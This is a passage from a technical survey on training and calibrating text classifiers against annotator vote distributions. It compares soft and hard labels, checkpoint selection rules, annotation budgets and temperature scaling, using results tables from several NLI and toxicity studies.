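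A target built from confidence estimates the annotators' average belief about the right answer, which can differ greatly from their votes. If everyone chooses neutral with 60% confidence and gives entailment as a second choice, the target for neutral is 0.6, although its vote share is 1. This suits Wu and colleagues, who assume one true label, but it would distort a forecast of how people vote. The agreement step can also reduce the influence of annotators who share a consistent minority view, because they agree less often with the rest. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the opposite problem, that poor annotators who agree with one another would look reliable.

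### Models that assume one true label

The Dawid–Skene method treats all disagreement as error. Its probabilities for each item's hidden class can serve as a soft target. Kohli applied it to DICES-990 and to DICES-350, a smaller dataset in which 104 to 123 people rated each conversation. The resulting labels were almost hard, with one class given a probability above 0.99 on 92% of the items in DICES-990 and 98% in DICES-350.

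With ten votes per item on DICES-350, the entropy of the Dawid–Skene labels correlated at 0.23 with the entropy of the full vote, compared with 0.63 for raw vote shares. In the fitted model, annotators recognized a truly safe reply only 50% to 61% of the time, so it counted much of the disagreement over safe replies as incompetence. Because the reference was the raw vote of the whole pool, this comparison can't show which labels are closer to a true answer, if there is one. Kohli did not train classifiers on either set of labels.

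Dawid–Skene labels can work well when there is a true answer. In Wu and colleagues' experiments without confidence ratings, they scored 71.7 on the vaccine tweets, slightly above the 71.0 of ordinary soft labels. They scored only 19.6 on the disinformation articles, which have ten classes and few votes. Estimating a separate error pattern for every annotator requires many overlapping votes.

Gruber and colleagues fitted a simpler model to the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, assuming that all annotators share one pattern of errors. They estimated that when the hidden class is neutral, 79% of votes are for neutral, 14% for entailment and only 7% for contradiction. An item with 60 votes for neutral and 40 for contradiction therefore fits the contradiction class far better, and the model assigns it to that class with near certainty. Gruber and colleagues defend this by arguing that each statement's writer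 had one class in mind. But the model's output would be a badly wrong target for predicting votes, since 60% of annotators chose neutral.

*NUTMEG* relaxes the assumption that each item has a single true label by allowing each group of annotators its own. The dataset has to record each annotator's group, and the method still treats disagreement within a group as error.

### More items or more votes per item

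With a fixed number of votes, collecting more votes per item means labeling fewer items. Kohli's curves don't show which is better because they hold the items fixed. Going from three votes to ten on 2,179 items takes 15,253 extra votes, enough to label about 5,000 new items with three votes each.

In theory, an annotation budget should usually be better spent on new items than on more votes per item. With n items and m votes on each, the noise that random votes add to the average gradient is proportional to 1/(n × m), so it depends only on the total number of votes. The error from training on a limited range of texts falls only as n grows. One vote on each of many texts should therefore do at least as well as several votes on fewer, as long as suitable texts are free and the model can pool information across similar ones.

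The best-known experiment seems to show the reverse. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Capturing Label Distribution*, replaced 10,000 NLI items that had one label each with 1,000 items that had ten votes each, and fine-tuned RoBERTa on the single-label items first and the ten-vote items second. The results on the MNLI part of ChaosNLI were:

| Total votes | Training data | KL divergence | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, 100-vote majority |
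|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | One label per item | 0.753 | 62.8% | 57.8% |
| 150,000 | With 1,000 ten-vote items | 0.183 | 61.6% | 68.4% |
| 15,000 | One label per item | 0.686 | 55.2% | 49.6% |
| 15,000 | With 1,000 ten-vote items | 0.269 | 54.6% | 55.4% |

These gains are large, but the source of the items changed along with the number of votes per item. The ten-vote items came from ChaosNLI, like the test items, whereas the items they replaced came from the ordinary training collections. The new items were therefore more contested, and their votes came from the same annotator pool as the test votes. Training on a single vote for each of the same 1,000 items would have shown how much of the gain came from the change of source. The swap also lowered accuracy against the original labels from 66.8% to 62.4% on the SNLI part with 15,000 votes.

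Zhang and colleagues also gave the multi-vote items 5, 10 or 20 votes each while keeping the total number of votes fixed, and saw no change. This is a fairer test, since the items presumably all came from ChaosNLI, and it fits the theory that the total matters most. A longer version of the work, *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (Zhang, Gong and Choi, 2021), compares 1,000 items with one vote each to 500 items with two. The two-vote set did slightly better on the SNLI part, with a KL divergence of 0.453 against 0.467, but the difference is within the reported variation between runs.

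Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, used dialogues in which three annotators had labelled each turn for emotion. They predicted one annotator's vote from the others' votes on the same turn. Across three datasets, the second vote improved the log score by only 32% to 38% as much as the first. Much of the information in a second vote is therefore already in the first, although the experiment measured how well votes predict another vote, not how well they train a text classifier.

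Gruber and colleagues recommend collecting more votes per item rather than labelling more items. Their estimates of the boundaries between hidden classes were unstable with 1,000 items and five votes each. With 50 items and 100 votes each, the same total, individual estimates still varied, but their average was close to the full-data result. However, their model doesn't use the text, so it can't use votes on one item to improve its estimates for similar items. A text classifier can, which makes it workable to collect only a few votes per item.

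Test sets need more votes per item than training sets. A model that reproduced the 100-vote distribution exactly would have an entropy correlation of only about 0.44 if each test item had three votes, and 0.85 with twenty. A team that wants to know whether its classifier recognizes contested items could therefore collect three to five votes on each training item and twenty or more on each test item.

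## Choosing the number of fine-tuning epochs

Votes on held-out items are also useful for deciding when to stop training. Hard-label loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the given labels, so extra epochs tend to raise its confidence whether or not they improve its accuracy. Soft-label loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the vote shares, which limits confidence. A soft-label model can still train for too long, however, because shares based on a few votes contain chance variation that the model can memorize.

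### One run, two best checkpoints

Suppose every item in a held-out set has a 60–40 annotator distribution over two classes, and the same class always has the majority. A training run saves four checkpoints. The model picks the majority class on every item at all four, but with increasing confidence:

| Confidence | Accuracy | Loss against the majority label | Loss against the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
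| 0.60 | 100% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 100% | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 100% | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.97 | 100% | 0.03 | 1.42 |

The loss against the majority label is lowest at the last checkpoint and would fall further with more training, while the loss against the votes is lowest at the first checkpoint and more than doubles by the last. Accuracy is the same throughout, so if the checkpoint is chosen by accuracy, the choice depends on how the software breaks ties. The same run can therefore produce a final model with a confidence of 0.60 or 0.97, depending only on the stopping rule.

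### When some held-out predictions are wrong

Real models make mistakes on held-out items, and confident mistakes add heavily to the majority-label loss. At a confidence of 0.97, the loss is 3.51 for a wrong prediction and 0.03 for a right one, so one mistake adds as much loss as 115 correct predictions. The majority-label loss therefore starts to rise at some point in training.

Suppose the items still split 60–40, but the model picks the less popular class on 10% or 20% of them:

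| Confidence | Majority-label loss, 90% accuracy | Majority-label loss, 80% accuracy | Vote loss, 90% accuracy | Vote loss, 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 1.49 | 1.56 |

If the model is equally confident on every item, the majority-label loss is lowest when that confidence equals the model's accuracy, which is 0.9 or 0.8 here. The vote loss is lowest when confidence equals the average share of votes for the predicted class, which is 0.58 or 0.56. The two stopping rules differ most when the majority label is easy to predict but the votes are divided. On a harder task, the model makes more mistakes, so the majority-label rule stops training earlier.

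Kohli's NLI results fit this pattern. The hard-label model, with its checkpoint selected by majority-label loss, had an accuracy of 76.9% and a voted-label ECE of 0.036. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so its average confidence was between 0.73 and 0.81. The soft-label model was about as accurate, but its ECE was 0.098, so its average confidence could have been as low as 0.68.

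Small panels have a similar effect because they make the majority label unreliable. If each 60–40 item has only five votes and a model always picks the more popular class, the majority-label loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.68. This is the chance, calculated earlier, that the more popular class wins the vote. It is close to the vote share of 0.60 only because the labels are noisy.

### Memorizing a panel's votes

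Early in training, a model tends to pool the votes on similar texts. Later it may memorize the votes on individual training texts, including their chance variation. Fitting that variation doesn't help on held-out texts, because the chance variation in their votes is different.

How much a model can lower its training loss by memorizing depends on the target. Suppose many similar training texts each have five votes drawn from a 60–40 annotator distribution. A model that gives them all the same prediction does best at 0.6, with an average soft-label loss of 0.673. A model that has memorized each text can instead predict its observed vote share, such as 0.8 for a four-to-one split or 1 for a unanimous vote, which lowers the average training loss to 0.556. The reduction of 0.12 comes entirely from fitting chance variation in the votes.

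With majority labels from the same panels, the shared prediction has a loss of 0.62, which a model can reduce to zero by memorizing every label. That reduction is about five times as large as the one for soft labels. With more votes per text, the reduction for soft labels shrinks to 0.05 at ten votes and about 0.005 at 100. Soft labels based on many votes therefore contain little chance variation to memorize, but those based on three or five votes contain enough to make overtraining a real concern.

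These figures don't show how quickly a network memorizes its targets. The speed depends on the network, the learning rate and the number of items, so researchers monitor the loss on held-out data instead of calculating the best epoch in advance.

### Rules for stopping

The simplest rule is to fix the number of epochs in advance, and the usual number for fine-tuning dates from early work on BERT. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT*, chose between three, four and five epochs. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, used three, which they called standard practice. Fixing the number treats every model in a comparison alike, but it can favour one training target over another if they need different amounts of training.

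A grid search trains a separate model for each candidate number of epochs and keeps the best. Picking a checkpoint from one long run takes less compute, but the two methods aren't equivalent if the learning rate depends on the planned length of training. Wu and colleagues planned 20 epochs, raising the learning rate during the first and then lowering it linearly. If the rate reaches zero at the end, it is still at 79% of its peak after five epochs. In a run planned for five epochs, it would have reached zero by then, so the final model would differ from the longer run's fifth-epoch checkpoint.

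Early stopping ends a run when a validation score stops improving. Patience is the number of epochs allowed without an improvement, and tolerance is the smallest change that counts as one. With a patience of two and the vote loss as the score, the run in the first example would stop at the third checkpoint and return to the first, but with the majority-label loss it would continue. Patience guards against stopping because of a random fluctuation, but the score determines which model counts as best.

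There are three obvious scores for choosing a checkpoint:

- Accuracy, or F1, measures decisions directly but ignores confidence. It also changes in coarse steps. In Kohli's validation set of 467 items, each item is worth 0.2 percentage points.
- The majority-label loss takes confidence into account but favours a model that forecasts which label wins the vote.
- The vote loss favours a model that forecasts the vote shares. KL divergence picks the same checkpoint.

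The vote loss can be estimated from a few votes per validation item. It is the average loss over individual votes, so a small panel makes it noisier but doesn't bias it, and the noise shrinks as the total number of votes grows. With 467 of the 60–40 items and five votes on each, the vote losses of the checkpoints at 0.75 and 0.90 differ by 0.26, and the sampling of votes adds a standard deviation of only about 0.01 to that difference. Checkpoints with nearly equal losses would be harder to separate, but choosing the wrong one would make little difference.

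Researchers also have to decide how often to score the model on validation data during training. Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT hundreds of times on each of four datasets and compared scoring it once at the end, once per epoch and ten times per epoch. They recommend more frequent scoring, which led them to models with better validation results. Some of the gain is automatic, because the best of 30 scores from a three-epoch run can't be lower than the best of the three end-of-epoch scores included in them. A separate test set is needed to measure how much of the improvement carries over to new data.

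The same experiments show why choosing an epoch from a single run is unreliable. Dodge and colleagues changed only the random seeds for the data order and the final layer's starting weights. On RTE, which has about 2,500 sentence pairs, validation accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points between runs, partly because some runs failed to learn the task. On a sentiment dataset with 67,000 training items, it was only 0.3 points.

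### What published studies did

*Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty*, one of the studies below, used a grid search. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues published it in November 2025 and revised it in July 2026 as *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, the title cited earlier. The update counts in the table are calculated from each dataset's size and the batch size.

| Study | What the researchers trained | Epochs | Total updates | How they chose the final model |
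|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | DeBERTa-v3-base | 5 | about 685 | Lowest validation loss, using each model's own target |
| Ohman and Koufakou | BERT-base | up to 10 | up to 840 | Highest validation macro-F1, with a patience of 2 |
| Bisharat and colleagues | DeBERTa-v3-base | 8 | about 2,150 | Same number of epochs for every run |
| Wu and colleagues | BERT-large, further pretrained on tweets about COVID-19 | 20 | roughly 6,500–8,000 on vaccine tweets | Fixed number of epochs |
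| Singh and colleagues | Small head on a frozen network | up to 10, 15 or 20 | varies | Lowest validation loss in a grid search, with a patience of 5 |

The first four studies used the same peak learning rate, 0.00002, so their update counts are roughly comparable. Wu and colleagues trained for four times as many epochs as Kohli but made about ten times as many updates, because they had more items and used smaller batches. The number of epochs is therefore a poor measure of the amount of training unless the dataset size and batch size are also known.

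The rules for selecting checkpoints affect what these studies can show about soft labels. Kohli chose the hard-label model's checkpoint by its majority-label loss and the soft-label model's by its KL divergence from the votes, then scored both models against the votes. Only the soft-label checkpoint was therefore chosen for its fit to the votes, which is what the main measures assess. Kohli acknowledges the mismatch and, as a check, rescaled the logits of all the models. The soft-label model was still ahead. Choosing the hard-label checkpoint by its loss against the votes would have been a more direct check.

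Ohman and Koufakou had the opposite mismatch, since they chose checkpoints by macro-F1 against their hard labels. The soft-label models still had the lower cross-entropy against the vote shares. Choosing checkpoints by that cross-entropy might have widened the gap and perhaps lowered F1.

Bisharat and colleagues avoided both problems by training every model, including those for the additional datasets, for eight epochs with the same settings. This makes the comparison of targets fair at eight epochs. But if the hard-label model was already overconfident by then, stopping it earlier would have brought its predictions closer to the votes. Part of its disadvantage in Brier score may therefore come from training length.

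### Do soft labels allow longer training?

Singh and colleagues claim that soft-label models can train for more epochs without overfitting. They compared soft and hard labels on ChaosNLI, the POPQUORN politeness ratings, and 1,103 CIFAR-10H photographs chosen to range from annotator agreement to disagreement. They trained only a two-layer head on top of a frozen network.

For each dataset and target, they searched 108 combinations of learning rate, batch size, epoch limit, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and learning-rate schedule. The epoch limit was 10, 15 or 20. Early stopping could end a run sooner, after five epochs in which the validation loss hadn't improved by at least 0.0001. They kept the combination with the lowest validation loss and retrained it with ten random seeds. The selected settings were:

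| Dataset | Target | Epoch limit | Learning rate | Batch size | Updates per 1,000 training items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | Soft | 20 | 0.001 | 32 | 625 |
| ChaosNLI | Hard | 15 | 0.0001 | 16 | 938 |
| POPQUORN | Soft | 20 | 0.00001 | 8 | 2,500 |
| POPQUORN | Hard | 10 | 0.0001 | 32 | 313 |
| Photographs | Soft | 15 | 0.0001 | 16 | 938 |
| Photographs | Hard | 10 | 0.001 | 16 | 625 |

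The last column is calculated from the others and assumes that each run reached its limit.

The search selected a higher epoch limit for soft labels than for hard labels on all three datasets. If every limit were equally likely to be selected for either label type, this would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The validation curves also support a higher limit for soft labels, because the hard-label loss levelled off or rose earlier, while the soft-label loss stayed stable or kept improving for longer.

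The retrained models gave these results:

| Dataset | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, soft | KL divergence, hard | KL divergence, soft | Entropy correlation, hard | Entropy correlation, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 | 0.130 | 0.284 |
| POPQUORN | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 | 0.232 | 0.286 |
| Photographs | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 | 0.353 | 0.493 |

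KL divergence improved significantly on every dataset, but accuracy improved significantly only on ChaosNLI. The reductions in KL divergence were 32% on the photographs, 13% on ChaosNLI and 16% on POPQUORN, an average of 20%. Singh and colleagues give the average as 32%, which is the figure for the photographs alone.

These results support soft labels as a target, but they are weak evidence that soft labels allow longer training, because the selected settings differ in more than the number of epochs. On ChaosNLI, the soft-label model had the higher epoch limit but made a third fewer updates, because its batches were twice as large. Its learning rate was also ten times higher. On the photographs, the hard-label model's learning rate was ten times higher.

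Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives a rough measure of how far training can move the weights. The soft-label model used more epochs than the hard-label model on all three datasets, but by this measure it trained more only on ChaosNLI, where the product was 6.7 times as large. The product was 0.8 times as large on POPQUORN and 0.15 times as large on the photographs. This calculation ignores early stopping and reductions in the learning rate during training.

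The grid was also too narrow to locate the best number of epochs. Tuning selected the highest value, 20, for two of the three soft-label models, which might have done better with more. For two of the three hard-label models it selected the lowest value, 10, and fewer epochs might have worked just as well. Because of early stopping, the selected numbers are upper limits, not the epochs at which each model performed best.

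The two validation curves use different losses, so their heights aren't comparable. The entropy of the votes raises the soft-label curve by a constant without moving its minimum, so this offset doesn't explain why the hard-label curve started rising earlier. But the same model can reach its minimum at different epochs on the two losses, as in the 60–40 example, so a fair comparison would score both models on both losses after every epoch.

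The frozen network limits how far the result applies to fine-tuned transformers. Training can change how the head uses the encoder's features, but not the features themselves. In full fine-tuning, the encoder can also adapt to individual training texts, which gives the model more ways to memorize them. Accuracy on ChaosNLI suggests how different the two settings are. The soft-label head reached 55.3%, while Kohli's fully fine-tuned DeBERTa reached 73.9% even without earlier NLI training, though on a different split.

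Soft labels probably allow somewhat longer training, because a model gains less by memorizing them and they don't push predicted probabilities on contested examples towards 1. How large this effect is in a fine-tuned transformer is still uncertain. The choice of 20 epochs over 10 for a frozen network isn't a reason to double DeBERTa's training time.

### Confidence over successive epochs

Accuracy measures only whether the predicted class is right, so it would not reveal the problem in the 60–40 example. Early work on BERT that made extra epochs look harmless relied on this measure alone. Hao and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on MRPC, a small collection of sentence pairs, for five epochs and then for another 20. The error rate on held-out pairs barely changed, and they concluded that fine-tuning is robust to overfitting.

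Studies that measured confidence were less reassuring. He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognize pairs of questions with the same meaning. Throughout training, its average confidence rose on familiar question pairs, pairs of tweets, and even Wikipedia passages, to which the task doesn't apply. On those passages, it reached nearly 100% after three epochs. From the start, the model was more confident on the passages than on real question pairs, so He and colleagues conclude that early stopping can't solve the problem.

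Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found a similar pattern in image classifiers and in larger language models answering multiple-choice questions. Calibration error was lowest early in training, and later training worsened it in exchange for small gains in accuracy. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy, early | Accuracy, late | ECE, early | ECE, late |
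|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 93.0% | 93.4% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 95.3% | 96.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% |

With further training, Llama answered four more questions correctly per 1,000, but its expected calibration error (ECE) more than doubled. Qwen answered 14 more correctly with a much smaller increase in ECE, so the trade-off between accuracy and calibration varies a lot between models.

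Xie and colleagues looked for a well-calibrated early version of each model to use as a reference. For the language models, they used either the pretrained model or one with only 5 to 15 updates. Saving one checkpoint per epoch would miss such a model. But stopping as early as possible isn't always best. ResNet-50, an image network, was less accurate and worse calibrated at epoch 40 than at epoch 60, where its calibration error was lowest.

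The learning-rate schedule may explain part of the pattern in the image networks. On one dataset, ResNet-50 was best calibrated at epoch 60, when Xie and colleagues first cut the learning rate. On another, they made the first cut at epoch 40 and also took their early model from that epoch. The best epoch may depend on when the learning rate drops, so it shouldn't be carried over to a run with a different schedule.

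Xie and colleagues also give evidence that long training can hide which items are difficult. They divided photographs by whether the network was confident or uncertain about them early in training. As hard-label training continued, its confidence on the uncertain group rose until it nearly matched its confidence on the other group. If the same happens with contested texts, too many epochs would harm entropy correlation as well as average confidence. However, Xie and colleagues measured calibration against single correct answers, so their results don't show whether the network's early uncertainty matched human disagreement.

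Their remedy is to keep training but penalize the model for moving away from the early model's predictions. The main penalty is a KL divergence with a weight α between 0.1 and 0.3. Adding it to the hard-label loss is equivalent, apart from a constant and the overall scale, to training on the target

(hard label + α × early prediction) / (1 + α)

With α = 0.3, the target for the correct class is 0.93 if the early model gave that class a probability of 0.7, and 0.998 if it gave 0.99. The method therefore resembles label smoothing, but the amount of smoothing varies by item. It needs no extra votes.

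On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, this penalty reduced Llama3-8B's calibration error from 17.2% to 7.5%. Adding a second penalty, based on the early model's internal features, reduced it to 3.6%. Accuracy fell only from 81.3% to 80.9%. When Xie and colleagues used a later model as the reference, the error with both penalties was 9.7%. Much of the benefit therefore depended on choosing an early model.

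*Confident in a Confidence Score* (April 2026) shows that calibration doesn't always worsen steadily across epochs. The study covers translation, question answering and mathematics, with six language models and 12 ways of scoring a model's confidence in the text it generates. Its main measure, the prediction-rejection ratio, is 1 when the confidence score ranks good answers above bad ones perfectly and 0 when the ranking is random. In runs of ten epochs, the ratio fell by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next.

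That figure is an extreme case, the largest drop across 216 combinations of model, task and confidence score, each followed over several epochs. The ratio was worse at the last epoch than at the first in 110 of the 216 combinations, about as many as chance would produce, and only two of these declines were statistically significant. Confidence, measured by the average log probability of the generated words, rose in 51% to 68% of epoch-to-epoch changes, depending on the model and task. The ranking of a model's answers can therefore change unpredictably even when confidence tends to rise.

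These results concern generated text and a measure of ranking, so they provide little evidence about the ECE of a text classifier. They do suggest that judging a classifier's entropy correlation from a single checkpoint is risky, because that correlation also depends on how items compare with one another. The study recommends tuning both patience and tolerance when calibration matters.

### A selection procedure

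The following procedure is for an encoder fine-tuned on a few thousand items. It combines tested practices with inferences from the examples above.

1. Choose a validation score that matches how the probabilities will be used. To forecast how people will vote, use the cross-entropy against the vote shares. To forecast a panel's verdict, use the cross-entropy against the majority label. This step follows from the definitions of the losses, and accuracy can't replace either score.

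2. Set aside separate validation and test items, and keep all their votes. Three to five votes per validation item are probably enough to choose a checkpoint by the vote loss. This is an inference from the sampling calculation, since Kohli's experiments always used 100 votes for validation.

3. Set a limit that is likely to be too long, such as ten epochs, and extend it if the best checkpoint comes near the end. The number ten is a judgement based on the range of published settings. Singh and colleagues' grid shows the problem with a limit that is too low.

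4. Score the model several times per epoch and wait at least two epochs for an improvement before stopping. Dodge and colleagues tested frequent scoring, but with accuracy and similar measures on validation data, not with a loss against votes. The patience of two is the value that Ohman and Koufakou used, and it may be too short for a noisy score.

5. Repeat the run with several random seeds and report the selected epoch for each. The large differences between seeds in Dodge and colleagues' experiments support this step directly. If the best epoch varies widely, the average validation curve is a safer guide than any single run.

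6. To compare hard and soft labels, give both the same learning rate, batch size and schedule, and score every checkpoint on both losses. Then select one model by each loss for each target, which gives four models to test. If the hard-label model selected by its vote loss comes close to the soft-label model, much of the apparent benefit of soft labels came from when training stopped. This comparison is a proposal based on the mismatch in Kohli's selection rules. It needs votes on the validation and test items even for the hard-label models, but those models can still train on majority labels alone.

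## Calibrating after training compared with training on soft labels

Post-hoc calibration, like early stopping, can limit the confidence of a model trained on hard labels. Researchers finish training the model on majority labels, then correct its probabilities with a small formula fitted to items it did not train on. This takes little computation and does not change the network's weights. In one recent study, it did nearly as well as training on soft labels, but in another it achieved only a small part of the gain that soft labels gave.

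### Temperature scaling and the matrix map

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

qₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. The top class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The usual way to choose T is to minimize cross-entropy on held-out items, with either the majority labels or the vote shares as the target. The choice of target matters a great deal on contested items. Here is a model with logits (5, 1, −1) on an item whose votes split 62/25/13:

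| Temperature | Model's probabilities | Loss against the majority label | Loss against the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.98, 0.02, 0.00) | 0.02 | 1.80 |
| 2 | (0.84, 0.11, 0.04) | 0.17 | 1.06 |
| 4 | (0.63, 0.23, 0.14) | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| 8 | (0.48, 0.29, 0.23) | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The votes favour a temperature of about 4, where the prediction nearly matches them. The majority label favours the lowest temperature available.

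A more flexible method, Dirichlet calibration, multiplies the log probabilities by a matrix W and adds a number for each class:

new probabilities = softmax(W log q + b)

With three classes, W has nine entries and b has three, for 12 parameters in total. Temperature scaling is the special case in which W has 1/T along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and b is zero. The full map can also raise the probability of a class that the model predicts too rarely, or change how the leftover probability divides between the other classes. On a severity scale, for example, it can move probability from "mild" to "moderate" whenever the model predicts "severe". Unlike temperature scaling, it can change the predicted class.

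Both methods use only the model's logits, so two texts with the same logits get the same corrected probabilities, even if annotators agree about one and split over the other. With two classes, temperature scaling can't change how items rank by uncertainty, and with three it usually changes the ranking very little. Post-hoc calibration therefore mainly corrects average confidence.

### Why majority labels give too low a temperature

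Tao and colleagues argue that fitting the temperature T to majority labels leaves a model too confident about how people vote. They consider contested items that share a majority class. Annotators choose that class with probability q, which is below 1, and the model gives it more than q on every item. Lowering T always reduces the majority-label loss on these items, whereas raising T reduces the vote loss until the model's probability has fallen to about q. The fitted T also depends on the clear items.

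The conclusion also holds under weaker assumptions. At the best temperature, the average logit under the model's scaled predictions equals the average logit under the target, which in the example above is 5 for the majority label and 3.22 for the votes. A higher average requires sharper predictions, and so a lower temperature. Majority labels therefore give a lower temperature than votes whenever the model, on average, assigns a higher logit to the majority class than to the class of a randomly drawn vote, as almost any competent classifier does.

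The argument gives the direction of the error but not its size. The two temperatures are almost equal if annotators rarely disagree, and close if each "majority" label comes from very few votes. With a single annotator per item, the majority label is a random vote, so ordinary temperature scaling already targets the annotator distribution. Tao and colleagues found that ordinary temperature scaling on photographs left a higher true-label ECE as they used more votes per image, which fits this account.

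They also argue that the remaining error grows with disagreement, assuming that the model's confidence is unrelated to how contested an item is. That assumption is too strong for some models. Even Kohli's hard-label classifier had an entropy correlation of 0.487, so it was already less confident on many contested items.

### Vote-fitted temperatures on NLI

Tao and colleagues measured the effect on RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-v3-base models fine-tuned on ordinary MNLI labels. They fit each calibration method on half of ChaosNLI and tested it on the other half. The models themselves never trained on ChaosNLI votes.

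| Calibration | Fitted to | RoBERTa: true-label ECE | RoBERTa: log score | DeBERTa: true-label ECE | DeBERTa: log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.8% | 1.384 | 36.0% | 2.148 |
| Temperature | Majority labels | 10.6% | 0.886 | 11.6% | 0.900 |
| Dirichlet map | Majority labels | 11.6% | 0.889 | 12.7% | 0.895 |
| Temperature | Vote shares | 3.2% | 0.862 | 3.5% | 0.877 |
| Temperature | One vote per item | 2.8% | 0.862 | 3.2% | 0.877 |
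| Dirichlet map | Vote shares | 2.6% | 0.839 | 3.2% | 0.836 |

The target used to fit the correction mattered more than the correction's form. For DeBERTa, the temperature (T) was 3.81 when fitted to majority labels and 5.28 when fitted to vote shares. With majority labels as the target, neither the more flexible Dirichlet map nor a version of temperature scaling that sets a different T for each item, based on the model's logits, improved on a single T.

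One random vote per item was enough to fit the temperature because, as shown earlier, a random vote has the same expected loss as the soft label. The noise that hampers network training matters little here, since the temperature is a single number estimated from about 1,550 votes. The slightly lower ECE with one vote than with 100 is probably chance. As calculated earlier, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a true-label ECE of about 2.7% on a test set of this size, so true-label ECE can hardly distinguish the last three rows.

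How much annotator votes seem to add depends on the measure. Compared with no calibration, the Dirichlet map fitted to votes lowers RoBERTa's ECE by 25 percentage points. Ordinary temperature scaling achieves 68% of that reduction and 91% of the reduction in log score. Most of the initial loss came from extreme overconfidence, which can be detected from majority labels alone.

Tao and colleagues also tried fitting T without votes. They measured the average probability that the uncalibrated model gave to classes other than the majority label, smoothed every majority label by that amount, and fitted T to the smoothed labels. True-label ECE fell to 4.2% for RoBERTa and 2.7% for DeBERTa. This works only when that average probability is close to the annotators' average disagreement, which a developer can't check without votes. On one set of skin images with simulated annotators, the method left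 an ECE of 15.5%, compared with 7.1% for a temperature fitted to votes.

Dogah found the same direction of error in July 2026 with three smaller language models. The Brier scores on ChaosNLI were:

| Model | Part of ChaosNLI | Accuracy | Temperature from majority labels | Temperature from votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | SNLI | 74.8% | 0.184 | 0.140 |
| BERT-base | SNLI | 71.2% | 0.206 | 0.156 |
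| BERT-large | SNLI | 53.4% | 0.318 | 0.265 |
| DistilBERT | MNLI | 50.1% | 0.302 | 0.169 |
| BERT-base | MNLI | 53.1% | 0.284 | 0.165 |
| BERT-large | MNLI | 52.3% | 0.232 | 0.158 |

The temperature fitted to annotators' votes was about 2.2 to 3.5 times the one fitted to majority labels. The gap remained when Dogah replaced temperature scaling with isotonic regression, which fits a flexible rising curve for each class.

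These gaps probably overstate the effect of the target. Dogah fitted one temperature on a separate validation set with ordinary labels and the other on half of ChaosNLI itself, so the items changed along with the labels. The vote-fitted temperature also minimized the Brier score directly, while the other minimized cross-entropy. Tao and colleagues fitted both temperatures on the same items with the same loss, so their comparison better isolates the effect of the target.

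The study's claim about model size is weaker still. As the models get larger, the gap grows from 0.045 to 0.053 on the SNLI part but shrinks from 0.134 to 0.074 on the MNLI part. Dogah treats the MNLI result as inconclusive because accuracy there was only 50–53%, which the paper describes as near chance. That is an exaggeration, since random guessing among three classes would score 33%, but these are poor classifiers. BERT-large was only 53.4% accurate on the SNLI part, so the same objection applies to the upward trend there, which depends partly on that model.

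### Matched models on cyberbullying comments

Neither study trained a soft-label model for comparison, but Bisharat and colleagues did. They compared two models that used the same encoder, data and settings and differed only in their training target. Each model estimates the probability that a comment is worse than mild and the probability that it is severe. One was trained on majority labels, and the other on the share of annotators whose ratings were above each threshold.

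They then gave both models the same 12-parameter map, fitted to vote shares. They fitted it using predictions on comments that the network had not trained on, and tested it on a separate part of the data. Without this step, the soft-label model would have had an unfair advantage because only it would have had access to the votes.

Even a perfect model can't score zero here, because the five votes on a comment are only a sample. Bisharat and colleagues put the best achievable Brier score at 0.069 and call it the sampling-noise floor. The last column shows how much of the distance from 0.294 to that floor each method covers. The figures for the vote-fitted temperature and the uncalibrated soft-label model are calculated from those methods' Brier scores.

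| Training target | Calibration | Brier score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | None | 0.294 | 0% |
| Majority labels | Temperature, fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| Majority labels | 12-parameter map, fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| Majority labels | Temperature, fitted to votes | 0.161 | 59% |
| Majority labels | 12-parameter map, fitted to votes | 0.144 | 67% |
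| Soft labels | None | 0.155 | 62% |
| Soft labels | 12-parameter map, fitted to votes | 0.137 | 70% |

Temperature scaling with majority labels removes half of the gap without using disagreement information. Fitting to votes instead improves the score by about 0.02 for both temperature scaling and the map. The calibrated hard-label model scores better than the uncalibrated soft-label model. When both models use the map, training on soft labels still improves the score, but only by 0.007.

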